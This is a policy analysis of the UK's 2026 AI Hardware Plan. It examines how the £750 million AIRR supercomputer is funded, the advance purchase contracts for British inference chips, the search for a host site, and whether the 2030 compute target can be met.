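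If the money for the AI supercomputer comes from the AIRR's Spending Review allocation, the plan would be less generous than its headline suggests but more secure, because the Treasury has already agreed to the funding. Labour could cancel the first Edinburgh machine partly because no department had a budget for it. If the money is additional, DSIT would have needed another £650 million or more after the Treasury had set its budget, and the public documents do not show where that came from.

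### Starmer's "sovereign compute strategy"

Starmer opened London Tech Week on 8 June by announcing "a new strategy to develop sovereign compute capability". He used "sovereign" to mean, broadly, under British control. The phrase suggested a second policy alongside the AI Hardware Plan, which Kendall, the technology secretary, launched at the same event.

There seems to have been only one. Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, named three parts of his strategy, and all of them are in Kendall's plan:

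- About £400 million to buy specialist AI chips is the chip money within the £750 million supercomputer.
- The "testbed for AI compute systems" that he wanted to turn into a national capability is the Scaling Inference Lab, which DSIT described in almost the same words.
- The "multi-billion pound infrastructure programme" is very probably the National Cloud Infrastructure Programme.

Computer Weekly used "sovereign compute strategy" in its headline but reported the £400 million as part of the £1.1 billion and mentioned no other document. DSIT treated the two announcements as one. In July it told possible hosts that the prime minister had announced the £750 million machine at London Tech Week, although the published text of his speech mentions only the £400 million for chips.

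No separate strategy appears to have followed. Starmer resigned on 22 June, two weeks after the speech. In July DSIT named the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the AI Hardware Plan as the policies behind the new machine, and in December the Cabinet Office reported progress only against the Hardware Plan. A total of British commitments should therefore include no money for the strategy beyond the £1.1 billion.

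Hazell, at the Bristol supercomputing centre, thought the week's announcements were a real step forward for British AI, but that the benefit would depend on how quickly Britain could turn its policies, computers, chips and skilled people into "a coherent national strategy". Three weeks after Starmer resigned, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advised the next prime minister to strengthen Britain's control over technology by building on national strengths and on alliances.

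### How people received the plan

ITPro's *UK’s AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry as government bets big* reported that the chip industry welcomed the plan. The four supporters quoted in the UK government's press release all have a part in the plan and something to gain from it. Playground Global will run the new fund, the UK Semiconductor Centre is helping to design the innovation programme, Arm is a partner in the skills programme, and the start-up Oriole Networks is using the Scaling Inference Lab. Their support is useful evidence that the plan offers companies things they want, but weak evidence that it is good value for the public.

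Joost Verbek of Oriole, which makes equipment that uses light to move data between chips, approved of the plan. He told Raconteur the important change was that the government was "becoming a customer as well as an investor". A young hardware company can often find investors before it finds anyone willing to run its product in a working system. Verbek saw the plan as a beginning and thought Britain would need "sustained investment over time" to stay competitive.

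Raconteur questioned who would get the money. DSIT said it wanted British-designed chips in the supercomputer and that British firms were well placed to compete, but it did not guarantee them any of the £400 million. Raconteur also noted that several prominent British chip companies have foreign owners. The first doubt has weakened since December, when the three firms that won advance purchase contracts were all British. It is still not known who will get the £250 million for the later purchase.

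NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, worried about the opposite risk, that Britain might try to do too much alone. Its head of government affairs, Kat Sommer, said in *News Reaction* (2026) that sovereignty "should not be confused with isolationism". DSIT had taken largely the same view in the plan, writing that Britain would not try to copy every part of the global supply chain and would keep buying from established foreign suppliers. The experts in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* saw the plan as a move from abstract policy towards practical control of important digital resources.

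The government's economic case for the plan deserves more doubt than it received. The government expected the global market for AI chips to reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, and said that a 5 per cent share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue (about £37 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used). But a study commissioned by DSIT and published on the same day estimated the revenue of the whole British semiconductor sector at £10.6 billion in 2024-25, and forecast about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if growth was high. The government's figure for AI chips alone is more than twice that high-growth forecast for chips of all kinds. It illustrates the size of the market but is a poor forecast of what the £1.1 billion will buy.

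The coverage included little from political opponents, and neither Computer Weekly nor Raconteur reported a response from an opposition party. As a result, the obvious question for an opposition to ask, how much of the money was new, went largely unexamined.

### Announcing the same money again

The complaint that ministers announce the same sums repeatedly has some support. The government announced the AIRR's £1 billion three times in six weeks in 2025, beginning with the London Tech Week speech covered in Computer Weekly's *Starmer opens London Tech Week with £1bn AI boost* (2025), and again in January 2026. If the £750 million comes from that £1 billion, the government presented most of the £1 billion as new at London Tech Week exactly a year after first announcing it there.

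The Sovereign AI fund has a similar history. It appeared in the Spending Review in June 2025, in a package of AI announcements that November, at its formal launch in April 2026 and then in the Hardware Plan. In August the government opened a £100 million competition for start-ups that could improve public services, and called it "the latest part of Sovereign AI’s support". Narayan had already listed research funding and help with procurement among the uses of the £500 million, so the competition probably draws on the same fund. It is separate from the £100 million that DSIT had first set aside for buying chips.

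When asked about funding, the government has tended not to say how much of it is new. In February 2025 an MP asked whether DSIT had received additional funding for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, replied that the plan was "fully funded". But a department can fully fund a plan without additional money by spending less on something else. When Raconteur asked about the Hardware Plan, a DSIT spokesperson defended its design, saying it "backs British chip firms at every stage, from invention through to procurement and scaling". That description is fair, but it leaves out how much of the money was new.

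A better defence is that large projects produce real news at several stages. In 2025 the public learned how much the AIRR would get. In June 2026 it learned that most of this would probably go on one machine, with £400 million for specialised chips, and in December which companies had won the first contracts. Chip companies could not have planned around the "over £1 billion" in 2025, because nobody had said what it would buy. Each announcement was worth making. The fault was calling the £750 million new without giving its history, as DSIT had done for the £100 million and the UK government for the skills money.

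The same problem affected the first progress report. On 8 December 2026 the Cabinet Office said the government had delivered "more than £300 million of investment" under the plan in six months. The sums in its list of achievements come to about £255 million:

- £146.8 million in chip contracts, which ministers had announced that week
- £48 million for semiconductor skills
- £35 million in calls for research proposals
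- up to £25 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, which is private support

The list also includes investments by Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank, but gives no amounts for them. These may make up the difference, although Sovereign AI's money is outside the £1.1 billion. "Delivered" also overstates progress on the other items. The government had signed the chip contracts, but the supercomputer that will use the chips did not yet exist, and a call for proposals comes before any grant is made.

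Some of the delivery came before the plan. The Cabinet Office counted 700 undergraduates with semiconductor bursaries, which equals the 300 places for 2025-26 plus the 400 for 2026-27. The first 300 students had been promised bursaries in 2025-26, the academic year that was ending when Kendall launched the plan.

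## Paying for British chips before they are proven

The AI Hardware Plan gave the AIRR a second purpose, which is to create demand for new kinds of chip. Until 2026 the government had spent the AIRR's money on established chips, because researchers needed them. Ministers want £400 million of the new machine's £750 million budget to serve both purposes. In December 2026 they announced the first contracts, worth £146.8 million, with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The policy is a reasonable bet on a young industry. But the AIRR's users will probably get less computing for the money at first, and the government has not published the terms that determine who pays if the chips perform poorly.

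### Where the idea came from

Narayan told Parliament in June 2026 that "delivery partners" had bought the hardware for Isambard-AI and Dawn as part of purchases of whole systems, and that DSIT kept no central record of when they bought individual chips. For the new machine, DSIT planned to buy the specialised chips itself.

Advance market commitments (AMCs) were already under discussion by early 2025. In June of that year, a member of the House of Lords pointed out that DSIT's AI Opportunities Action Plan had recommended them as a tool for the future Sovereign AI unit.

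The prime minister's scientific advisers made the economic argument for British chips a month later, in the Council for Science and Technology's *Advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025). They expected sales of AI chips to grow by about 30 per cent a year until 2030, and wanted Britain to design chips and leave the manufacturing to foreign factories. They estimated that a leading-edge chip costs $50 million to $100 million to design and about another $100 million to make, while a factory costs about $20 billion.

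The Council wanted companies in Britain to launch 50 new AI chips in five years. Based on its own figures, that would cost $7.5 billion to $10 billion. It would also take about 5,000 chip designers on top of the 7,000 the industry already needed. If a tenth of Britain's electronic engineering graduates became chip designers, universities would supply about 4,500.

The Council did not recommend an AMC. Its six recommendations covered training, investment, and access to design tools and factories, which help companies produce chips but not find buyers. DSIT's Compute Roadmap, published the same month, addressed demand. It described a "bridge" between research and the market, in which national supercomputing centres would test new British technology and the public sector would buy some of it. Private data centres in the AI Growth Zones would then use the best of it on a large scale. DSIT hoped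 that one zone might eventually run entirely on British designs, from chips to software.

The Roadmap set no budget for this. The first sum came that November, when Narayan told a Lords committee that the government would spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers once companies had reached a performance benchmark (*New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal and Boost Jobs*, 2025). The promise was "subject to due diligence" because Britain had not tried an advance market commitment of this kind before, according to techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of "national renewal"* (2025). Kendall admitted that £100 million "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in America and China (*UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*).

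Narayan still described the commitment as "a deeply innovative procurement shift" in a Commons debate in March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026). Three months later, the AI Hardware Plan raised the commitment to £150 million and added the £250 million purchase that would follow it.

### How an advance market commitment works

Economists developed AMCs mainly for vaccines. A company may not develop a vaccine for poor countries if it doubts that anyone will pay for it, so donors promise in advance to buy one that works. Ministers modelled the chip scheme on the government's purchases of Covid vaccines. A scheme of this type normally has six steps:

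1. Specification: the buyer defines what the product must do. For an AI chip, this could be how much text a server must produce each second from a named model, how accurate the text must be, and how much electricity the server may use.
2. Bids: companies offer a quantity, a price and a date. The buyer examines their designs and finances, because there may be no finished product to test.
3. Award: the buyer signs binding contracts. The government reached this step in December 2026.
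4. Delivery: the company has its chips made, builds them into servers and ships them. DSIT wants the servers running in the first phase of the new machine, in early 2028.
5. Acceptance tests: the buyer checks the servers against the specification, ideally at the site where researchers will use them.
6. Payment: the buyer pays for whatever passes.

The specification is harder to write for chips than for vaccines, because AI changes while the chip is in production. A chip might pass a test based on the models of 2026 but run the models of 2028 badly. A vaguer test would allow for change, but a company and the government could more easily disagree about whether a chip had passed.

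### Who loses if a chip is late or slow

In the simplest kind of AMC, the company and its investors take nearly all the financial risk. If the chip never works, the government pays nothing, but it is left with a gap in its supercomputer and with the floor space and power it had reserved for the missing servers.

The Covid comparison does not show whether Britain has signed contracts of that kind. Some of Britain's vaccine contracts required payments before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, and a chip start-up may also need money early to pay a factory. If a company received 30 per cent of a £50 million contract in advance and then went bankrupt, the public could lose up to £15 million. A penalty for late delivery is also worth little if the company cannot pay it.

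A chip can also be poor value even if it arrives on time and passes its test. If chip costs fall as Clifford assumes, a pound buys about 50 per cent more operations each year. At that rate, a chip that matched the best GPU on price and speed in December 2026 would be well behind by early 2028. The public carries the risk of buying outdated chips unless the contracts compare them with whatever is on sale at delivery.

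Buying the chips separately also creates the risk that a start-up's servers will pass their own tests but work badly with the rest of the machine. It may then be hard to hold any one supplier responsible. At Bristol, HPE had to supply a complete system, whereas the new machine will combine hardware from at least three start-ups with conventional GPUs, storage and software that sends each job to a suitable chip. DSIT asked possible hosts how they would help to install, integrate, test and operate the new hardware, so some of this work will fall to a university or research centre that did not choose the chips.

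The government has announced the total value of the contracts and little else about them. It has not published:

- the performance benchmark
- each company's share of the money
- the number of servers and their delivery dates
- any payments due before delivery
- the penalties for late or slow chips
- how long the companies must provide software and repairs

Some of this, particularly prices, is commercially sensitive. The benchmark is much less so, and without it outsiders will not be able to tell whether a chip the government accepts is any good.

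### The awards

DSIT wrote in June 2026 that it would award the AMC "this summer", and repeated this in late July. The government did not announce the contracts until 6 December. By then Starmer had resigned and the government had abolished DSIT, which may explain some of the delay, though ministers gave no reason. The contracts use all but £3.2 million of the £150 million.

All three companies work on inference, where memory speed limits today's GPUs. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip has to read most or all of a model's internal numbers from memory. A GPU that reads 4 terabytes a second needs 17.5 milliseconds to read a model with 70 billion numbers of one byte each. That is about 500 times as long as the arithmetic, which, at about two operations per number, would take 0.035 milliseconds at the peak speed of an Isambard-AI chip.

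Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the model produces a word for each of them. This keeps the chip busy, but each user may wait longer. It helps less when one person needs a long answer quickly, or when an AI agent has to finish one step before starting the next.

Fractile aims to do the calculations inside or right beside the memory, so that the numbers hardly have to move. It is also writing its own software and researching AI models so that it can design all the parts together. OLIX is tackling the same bottleneck with a design that combines memory on the chip with optical connections.

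Lumai, which grew out of research at the University of Oxford, uses light to do the arithmetic itself. In an optical processor, the brightness of a beam can represent a number. Passing the beam through a partly transparent material multiplies that number by another, and a detector adds up the beams that reach it. Thousands of beams can cross the same space at once, so the processor can do many multiplications in parallel with little energy. But ordinary electronics still have to turn data into light and back, which uses energy, and small errors in brightness limit the precision.

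| Company | Approach | Signs of maturity | Public investment besides the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractile | Calculates in or beside memory | Still developing its chips in November 2026; has raised over £665m since May | Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank, November 2026 |
| OLIX | Memory on the chip, optical connections | Raised at least £100m in a round announced in August 2026 | Sovereign AI, August 2026 |
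| Lumai | Calculates with light | Has a named product, the Iris server, which the AIRR will use | None announced with the contract |

Fractile is by far the best funded. It raised £165 million in May 2026 and over £500 million in November, at a valuation of more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026) reported that Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, put the November total at $720 million. The Cabinet Office reported the OLIX investment in *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). The government gave the rough size of each round but not of its own stake. Sovereign AI usually invests £10 million or less.

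These sums reflect investors' hopes. The government announced no measured speeds or power use with the contracts, so there is little public evidence of how well any of the three designs works outside its maker's laboratory.

### Where companies can test their chips

The Scaling Inference Lab is the main place for a start-up to gather such evidence. ARIA set it up, and Common AI runs it. Companies can build their chips into full systems there and run real AI models on them, and public money helps pay for larger systems than most start-ups could afford. DSIT also wants the lab to show successful hardware to the biggest potential customers, the cloud companies and leading AI developers.

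In December the Cabinet Office increased the new funding for the lab's expansion from £20 million to £25 million. It said the lab was already running real workloads on British hardware, but did not say whose hardware it was or how fast the workloads ran. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain’s AI startups* describes a separate competition, which the lab is also helping with, to find hardware and software that would make public AI computers more efficient.

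The AIRR Foundry at Durham University will be a small supercomputer with £9.8 million of funding, where British companies can show their hardware running AI models to possible customers and investors. A cloud company might rightly distrust results from a start-up's own laboratory and would learn more from a machine that someone else runs.

The government announced the Foundry two days after the chip contracts, so it cannot have helped officials choose the first three companies. It could help with the £250 million purchase for the supercomputer's second phase, due in 2029-30. Computer Weekly reported that this money would follow as the technologies mature.

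That order makes sense, because officials could see how the first chips perform before spending the larger sum. But the first phase is not due until early 2028, and suppliers will need time to make the second batch. If the first phase slips by even six months, officials may have to choose the next chips before researchers have used the first ones much, and rely more on the lab and the Foundry.

### Whether a first customer makes a difference

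Large customers want to see a new chip working in a real data centre before they buy, but a start-up needs a customer to get its chip into one. DSIT argued that many British companies would "struggle to move beyond prototype stage" without credible early customers. For example, Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed AI chips, raised hundreds of millions of pounds from investors but won too few customers away from Nvidia. The Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2024.

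Government contracts could help a company like that, though more through the reputation they bring than through the money. The Council for Science and Technology estimates that one leading-edge chip costs roughly £110 million to £150 million to design and make. All three contracts together would pay for about one chip, and an average share of £49 million would cover a third to a half of one, so private investors still have to pay for most of the development.

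The weak point in the argument is that one winner, Fractile, already had plenty of money. In a November 2025 statement, ministers aimed the AMC at start-ups that "currently struggle to get off the ground without investment" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th November 2025*, 2025). A year later Fractile raised more than £500 million, less than a month before it won its contract. An average share of the contracts would be less than a tenth of that.

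The commitment had been public for a year, so investors may have put money into Fractile partly because they expected the government to buy its chips, though outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered. The case for the commitment is probably stronger for Lumai, which has an unusual technology and no announced stake from Sovereign AI. Lumai's *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) welcomed the AMC as a landmark, but the company is a likely bidder. If most of the £146.8 million goes to the company that needed it least, the policy will have had less effect than the total suggests.

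### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Ministers also present the purchases as a way to rely less on foreign technology. Kendall argued that Britain needed more control because five companies had 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall hails ‘Brit-maxxing’ as Labour bets £1.1bn on AI chip race*. But that figure measures who controls computing capacity, so a British chip does not reduce it if one of those five companies buys the chip.

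The Council for Science and Technology had a more relevant worry, that a single dominant supplier would fill Britain's new data centres with its GPUs. It described a company with 90 per cent of the market and a gross margin of 75 per cent, so a chip that sells for £100 costs about £25 to produce. The Council thought the market would "inevitably" diversify because a rival could charge much less and still make a profit. If it does, British researchers will eventually have other suppliers even without the AMC, which would mainly affect whether any of those suppliers are British.

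British designs would also leave Britain dependent on foreign factories. The Council advised companies to use overseas chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and Intel, and named two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, as suppliers of the specialised design software. A war over Taiwan would stop deliveries of British chips made there, just as it would stop deliveries of American ones. American export controls might also apply to British chips that relied on American tools.

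Nvidia and AMD do not own leading-edge factories either, and they still earn most of the profit on their chips. A country that designs chips gets skilled jobs, tax revenue and some bargaining power, and can choose a different factory for the next design. These benefits are a good economic argument for designing chips, but they amount to much less than independence. They could also move abroad. The Council noted that Arm, Britain's best-known chip designer, belongs to SoftBank, is listed in New York and employs most of its staff outside Britain. Fractile's latest investors include CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company.

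### Energy, capacity and software

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade argued that using light could "massively" reduce the energy that AI needs. The first phase of the machine may draw 10 megawatts, so even a much smaller saving would be welcome. If the new chips used 5 megawatts to do work that would take GPUs 10 megawatts, they would save about £8.8 million a year at 20p per kilowatt-hour, or £44 million over five years. This is less than a third of what the government is paying for the chips, so low energy use alone would not make them good value.

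The chips also have to do a useful amount of work, and conventional chips set a high standard. £146.8 million would buy about 15 AI exaFLOPS at the price per exaFLOPS of Isambard-AI and its data centre, and more with newer GPUs. This comparison is unfair to inference chips in one way, because AI exaFLOPS measure arithmetic and these designs are meant to save time on memory. A fairer test would compare how many answers each system produces per pound.

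Software may limit how much of the capacity researchers can use. Most AI programs run easily on Nvidia's GPUs because developers have spent almost two decades writing and correcting software for them. Each of the three new designs needs its own software, which must be maintained, to translate models into instructions the chip can carry out. Early versions of such software often fail on unusual models. Researchers tend to use unusual models, so they may have more trouble than a company that runs one popular model.

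But inference is a sensible place to start. Researchers who want answers from a common model can send it questions without knowing which chip is running it, so a few engineers do the difficult work instead of hundreds of users. Sovereign AI has also invested in Callosum, a London start-up that develops ways to run AI models across several types of chip. Callosum's technology could make the machine much easier to use, though the technology is also new.

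The new chips should supplement a large supply of ordinary GPUs. DSIT plans to include some ordinary GPUs in the new machine, but has to pay for them and the data centre out of the remaining £350 million.

### The government as customer and shareholder

Under a pure advance market commitment, any company that meets the specification can sell, so officials don't have to predict which one will succeed. The British version relies more on officials' judgement. They chose three companies before the chips were ready, and a fourth company that builds a better chip in 2027 will have to wait for the £250 million purchase.

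Officials had to make some choice among designs, because a supercomputer has room for a limited number and their power and cooling must be planned. Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) described the aim as supporting "alternative computing architectures". Choosing three different approaches does spread the risk, because the plan can survive one failing if another works well.

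The government's part-ownership of Fractile and OLIX is a harder problem. It invested in both while the AMC award was pending, and a public contract can raise the value of its shares. It will also decide whether their chips pass the acceptance tests. No public evidence shows that the investments influenced the awards, but a minister who has called a company a national success will find it awkward to reject its product. An independent body could largely solve this problem by running the tests and publishing the results, which an honest supplier could also show to other customers.

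### What would count as success

The government expects its £146.8 million of support to create more than 450 jobs. That is about £326,000 a job, which would be poor value if jobs were the main purpose. Company valuations are not a much better measure. Narayan said in May 2026 that ministers would judge the Sovereign AI fund partly by whether it attracts private money and helps important companies grow and stay in Britain. Fractile had done well on growth and private money by November 2026, before the AIRR had received any Fractile chips.

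Performance figures should come from complete servers, because a chip can look efficient when the power used by its memory, cooling and conventional processors is left out. The most useful results would compare the new servers with the best GPUs on sale when the servers arrive, showing the cost and electricity each needs to produce the same answers at the same accuracy. The results should also include how often the new servers break down. Once the machine is open, its operators could publish the share of available hours researchers use on each type of chip. If researchers can choose freely and still queue for GPUs while the new servers stand idle, the new chips have not met their needs, even if they performed well in tests.

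Sales to customers that have no stake in the company and are not spending public money are the best evidence that the AMC has worked. A small trial order from a cloud company would be encouraging. A larger repeat order would be much stronger evidence, because the customer would already know how the chips perform and would have chosen them over Nvidia's with its own money.

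## Whether the new AI supercomputer can meet its dates and the 2030 target

By early December 2026 the government had signed contracts for about a fifth of the new AI supercomputer's £750 million budget, but it had not named a site. The first phase is due in early 2028 but will probably be late or very small, unless the host already has a suitable building with enough power. Computing has become much cheaper since the government bought Isambard-AI, which makes the AIRR's target of 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030 more plausible. But the planned money will be enough only if prices keep falling and officials count the new specialised chips generously.

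### What DSIT plans to build

In its July 2026 notice to possible hosts, DSIT described a machine with these main parts:

- a "spine" of established chips for general AI work
- several modules of chips designed for inference
- storage and a fast network
- software that joins the parts and coordinates their work
- possibly a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to attempt some calculations that ordinary chips cannot do in a reasonable time

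DSIT wanted the machine to run AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a long series of steps by itself. One step might suit an inference chip and the next an ordinary GPU, so how useful the mixture is will depend largely on the software that coordinates the chips.

| Part of the budget | Sum | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First inference chips | £150m | £146.8m under contract |
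| Later specialised hardware | £250m | Purchase still to come, for the second phase |
| Established chips, data centre and other infrastructure | £350m | No contract announced |

The quantum module is outside this budget. DSIT said only that it might find more money for one.

The £350 million has the most to cover. When Durham University bid to host an AIRR machine in early 2024, it estimated that the building works for a new 10-megawatt data centre would cost about £60 million. At the same cost per megawatt, a 25-megawatt data centre would cost about £150 million, leaving about £200 million for established chips, storage and networking. This estimate is rough because building costs have changed since 2024, and a host with an existing hall would need less.

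DSIT plans to open the machine in two phases. The first, in early 2028, would use up to 10 megawatts and include the inference chips bought in December. The second, in the 2029-30 financial year, would bring the total to 20 to 30 megawatts. In June the UK government had said the machine would be deployed "in 2030". Both dates can be right only if the second phase opens between January and March 2030, the last three months of that financial year.

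### What a host has to prove

Only a British research organisation that was eligible for UKRI funding and had already run a large national computing service could lead an offer to host the supercomputer. A commercial data-centre company could join only as a partner. DSIT explained that the host would have to support researchers and experimental hardware as well as supply a building, and that public money spent on land and power should leave the country with lasting public assets.

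DSIT asked for evidence that the host could supply:

- 10 megawatts by early 2028 and up to 30 by 2029-30, with extra consideration for sites that could go higher
- space for the machine's whole life, with cooling for densely packed chips
- fast links to the national research network
- a team that had recently built and run something similar, and had solved problems with unfamiliar hardware
- itemised costs for the building, electricity and staff

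It also said it would consider how a site fitted the regional spread of research computing, which could count against places that already have a large machine.

The host needs recognised security certificates, or a credible plan to get them by December 2028. That deadline is at least nine months after the first phase is due to open, so researchers who work with patient records or other sensitive data may have to wait longer than others.

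### Where site selection stands

The process opened on 17 July 2026, as BTW Media reported, and closed on 10 August. Applicants had up to 500 words to describe the site and 250 to describe its power supply. DSIT could use such short answers to see who was interested, but hardly to choose a host. It planned to question some applicants further and then perhaps invite a shortlist to apply in a separate competition. On 8 December the Cabinet Office described the £750 million commitment as "advancing" without naming a host.

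Britain has looked for an AIRR host before and then dropped the project. In January 2024, UKRI's *Host sites for the next wave of UK government AI infrastructure* invited bids to host an AIRR expansion, with up to £500 million "potentially available" for hardware, staff, power and building work. Durham University proposed a data centre with room for up to 8,000 GPUs. It knew of competing bids from Cambridge, Edinburgh, the Hartree Centre, Bristol, University College London, Queen Mary University of London and Belfast, and expected ministers to name the winning sites around 1 March. Labour cancelled the £500 million that August.

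The 2024 process was further along than the present one, because UKRI was asking for bids, while in 2026 DSIT was only asking who might be interested. The universities that bid in 2024 got nothing for their work. The 2026 search is more credible because the Spending Review funded the AIRR expansion before DSIT began looking for a host.

The 2024 bidders are also a reasonable guide to who could lead an offer now, although they may not have done so. Several would need more power. Isambard-AI uses all the electricity available at its Bristol site, and the Edinburgh simulation machine will use 24 of the 30 megawatts available there.

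### Whether early 2028 is realistic

If "early 2028" means the end of March, the government had less than sixteen months left when it gave its December update. Three other projects suggest that a 10-megawatt site takes longer:

- Bristol needed about 23 months from winning the award to opening the whole of Isambard-AI, which uses half as much power. At that speed, DSIT would have had to choose a host by the end of April 2026, before it announced the machine.
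- The main building contract at Edinburgh runs for almost 19 months, although the computer room and power connection already existed. Work of that length would have had to start by the end of August 2026.
- Durham's 2024 plan was to have 4 megawatts by the end of that year and all 10 by the end of 2025, nearly two years after its bid. Bidders have every reason to be optimistic about dates.

DSIT has some flexibility because "up to 10MW" is a maximum, so a few cabinets of inference chips in a spare hall could count as the first phase. Isambard-AI's early users similarly had only 3 per cent of its chips. A prefabricated data centre would also save time, and an institution with an empty hall and unused power could be ready much sooner than Edinburgh. The most likely outcome is a small installation in 2028, with the full 10 megawatts following in 2029.

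A late data centre would also waste some of the money already committed. If a pound buys about 50 per cent more computing each year, as Clifford assumed, a chip left unused for a year because the data centre isn't ready loses a third of its value compared with a new one.

### What 420 AI exaFLOPS would cost

The AIRR needs another 399 AI exaFLOPS to reach its target. Suppose the first 21 cost £300 million, the amount it received for its first machines:

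£300 million ÷ 21 = £14.3 million per AI exaFLOPS

399 × £14.3 million = £5.7 billion

The government has promised just over £1 billion, or about £2.5 million per AI exaFLOPS. The price per exaFLOPS therefore has to fall to under a fifth of what it was in the first phase, or to about a fifth if the first phase cost £250 million, the lower figure Salmon gives.

Much of this fall in the price per exaFLOPS has already happened. Zenith cost £36 million, so if it has about 12 AI exaFLOPS, each cost about £3 million. The figure of 12 assumes that Dawn had about 2. The online tracker *UK public-sector AI compute* puts Dawn at 1, which would give Zenith about 6, at about £6 million each.

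Nvidia's prices support the lower estimate. The company doesn't publish them, but analysts put a rack of 72 chips from its GB200 generation, the one after Isambard-AI's, at about $3 million. Each rack is rated at 0.72 AI exaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. That comes to about £3.1 million per AI exaFLOPS, excluding the building.

| Price used | Per AI exaFLOPS | Cost of another 399 |
|---|---|---|
| First AIRR machines | £14.3m | £5.7bn |
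| Zenith, if Dawn had 1 | £6m | £2.4bn |
| Nvidia GB200 racks | £3.1m | £1.2bn |
| Zenith, if Dawn had 2 | £3m | £1.2bn |
| What the promised £1bn allows | £2.5m | £1bn |

The lower prices are close to what the government needs, and chips bought in 2028 or 2029 should be cheaper still. But the Zenith and Nvidia rows leave out data centres, which the first row includes. The government also plans to spend £400 million of the money on specialised chips, which it may not be able to rate in AI exaFLOPS.

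### What each part could add

The next table estimates how much capacity the planned spending would buy, first at £3 million per AI exaFLOPS and then at half that price. The second case is reasonable for 2028 if Clifford was right about falling costs. Both estimates assume £200 million for the established chips, after paying for the data centre. For rented cloud capacity, they spread DSIT's earmarked £250 million evenly over four years and assume that an Nvidia H100 chip costs £2 an hour in the first case and £1 in the second.

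| Source | AI exaFLOPS at £3m each | AI exaFLOPS at £1.5m each |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 21 | 21 |
| Zenith | 12 | 12 |
| Rented cloud | 14 | 28 |
| New machine, established chips (£200m) | 67 | 133 |
| **Total without specialised chips** | **114** | **194** |
| New machine, specialised chips (£400m), if equally fast for the money | 133 | 267 |
| **Total** | **247** | **461** |

Without the specialised chips, the AIRR would reach less than half of its target even if prices halved. With them it could pass 420, but only if they do as many operations per pound as ordinary GPUs. Fractile's and OLIX's chips should mainly save time on memory, so they could be excellent for researchers but add little to the official total. An optical processor like Lumai's may not do 8-bit arithmetic in the usual sense, in which case officials would have to choose an equivalent figure.

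Zenith adds only about 3 per cent of the 399 AI exaFLOPS. Rented capacity is the easiest part to increase quickly, because it counts only while someone is paying for it. At £2 an hour, renting 100 AI exaFLOPS of H100 chips for a month would cost about £37 million. A government short of the target in 2030 could meet it briefly by renting chips, but this would do little for a researcher with a year-long project.

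Isambard-AI may not last long enough to count towards the 2030 target. It will be five years old in 2030, and the National Audit Office says supercomputers often need replacing at about that age.

Electricity could be as tight a limit as money. Isambard-AI delivers about 4.2 AI exaFLOPS per megawatt, so a 30-megawatt machine with the same efficiency would deliver 126. A GB200 rack uses about 120 kilowatts, so 30 megawatts could power enough racks for at most about 180 AI exaFLOPS, before counting the power needed for cooling. Reaching the 400 in the cheaper case above would take more than twice the efficiency of those racks. Chips made in 2029 could reach that, but they would have to make up most of the machine, and the first phase will already have filled up to 10 megawatts with older ones.

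### Meeting the target with smaller numbers

Officials could close much of the gap by counting at a lower precision. Isambard-AI's rating is for 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's newer chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, which can take at most sixteen values, and are at least twice as fast with them as with 8-bit numbers. Counting at 4 bits raises the GB200 rack's rating from 0.72 to 1.44 AI exaFLOPS on the same hardware. In the table, the same change would raise the established chips' contribution from 67 to 133 at present prices.

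DSIT never gave the precision behind "AI exaFLOPS", so counting 4-bit operations would not contradict any published definition. It is also defensible, because companies now run many models at 4 bits with little loss of quality. But the total would no longer be directly comparable with the 2025 figure. If all 399 additional AI exaFLOPS were 4-bit, they would equal about 200 at 8 bits, and the AIRR would have grown about tenfold.

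The 2025 figure is also generous because it uses Nvidia's peak rating for each chip. *UK public-sector AI compute* gives that rating as 3.958 petaFLOPS for the H100, which has the same GPU design as Isambard-AI's chips. Nvidia assumes that half the numbers in one side of each calculation are zeros that the chip can skip, which doubles the speed. Most programs don't meet that condition. A new machine rated without the same assumption would look half as fast as it should when compared with Isambard-AI.

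A fair test would use one precision and one assumption about zeros for every machine, and show owned, rented and specialised capacity separately.

### Whether ministers still use the figure

The target is still official. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government's guidance page, still included "at least 20x by 2030" when officials updated it on 4 June 2026. Four days later, DSIT published the AI Hardware Plan, which mentions the £1 billion for the AIRR but not the twentyfold increase or the figure of 420. Neither figure appears in the July notice to hosts or in the list of achievements that the Cabinet Office published in December.

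Ministers have not withdrawn the target, and they may have left it out of the AI Hardware Plan because the plan was about chip companies. But when DSIT announced its largest AIRR machine, it did not say how many AI exaFLOPS the machine would have, although that machine has to supply most of the increase. The department may not have known, because the first inference chips were still out to tender and the rest were years away. If so, nobody could yet have shown that the budget was enough to reach 420 AI exaFLOPS.

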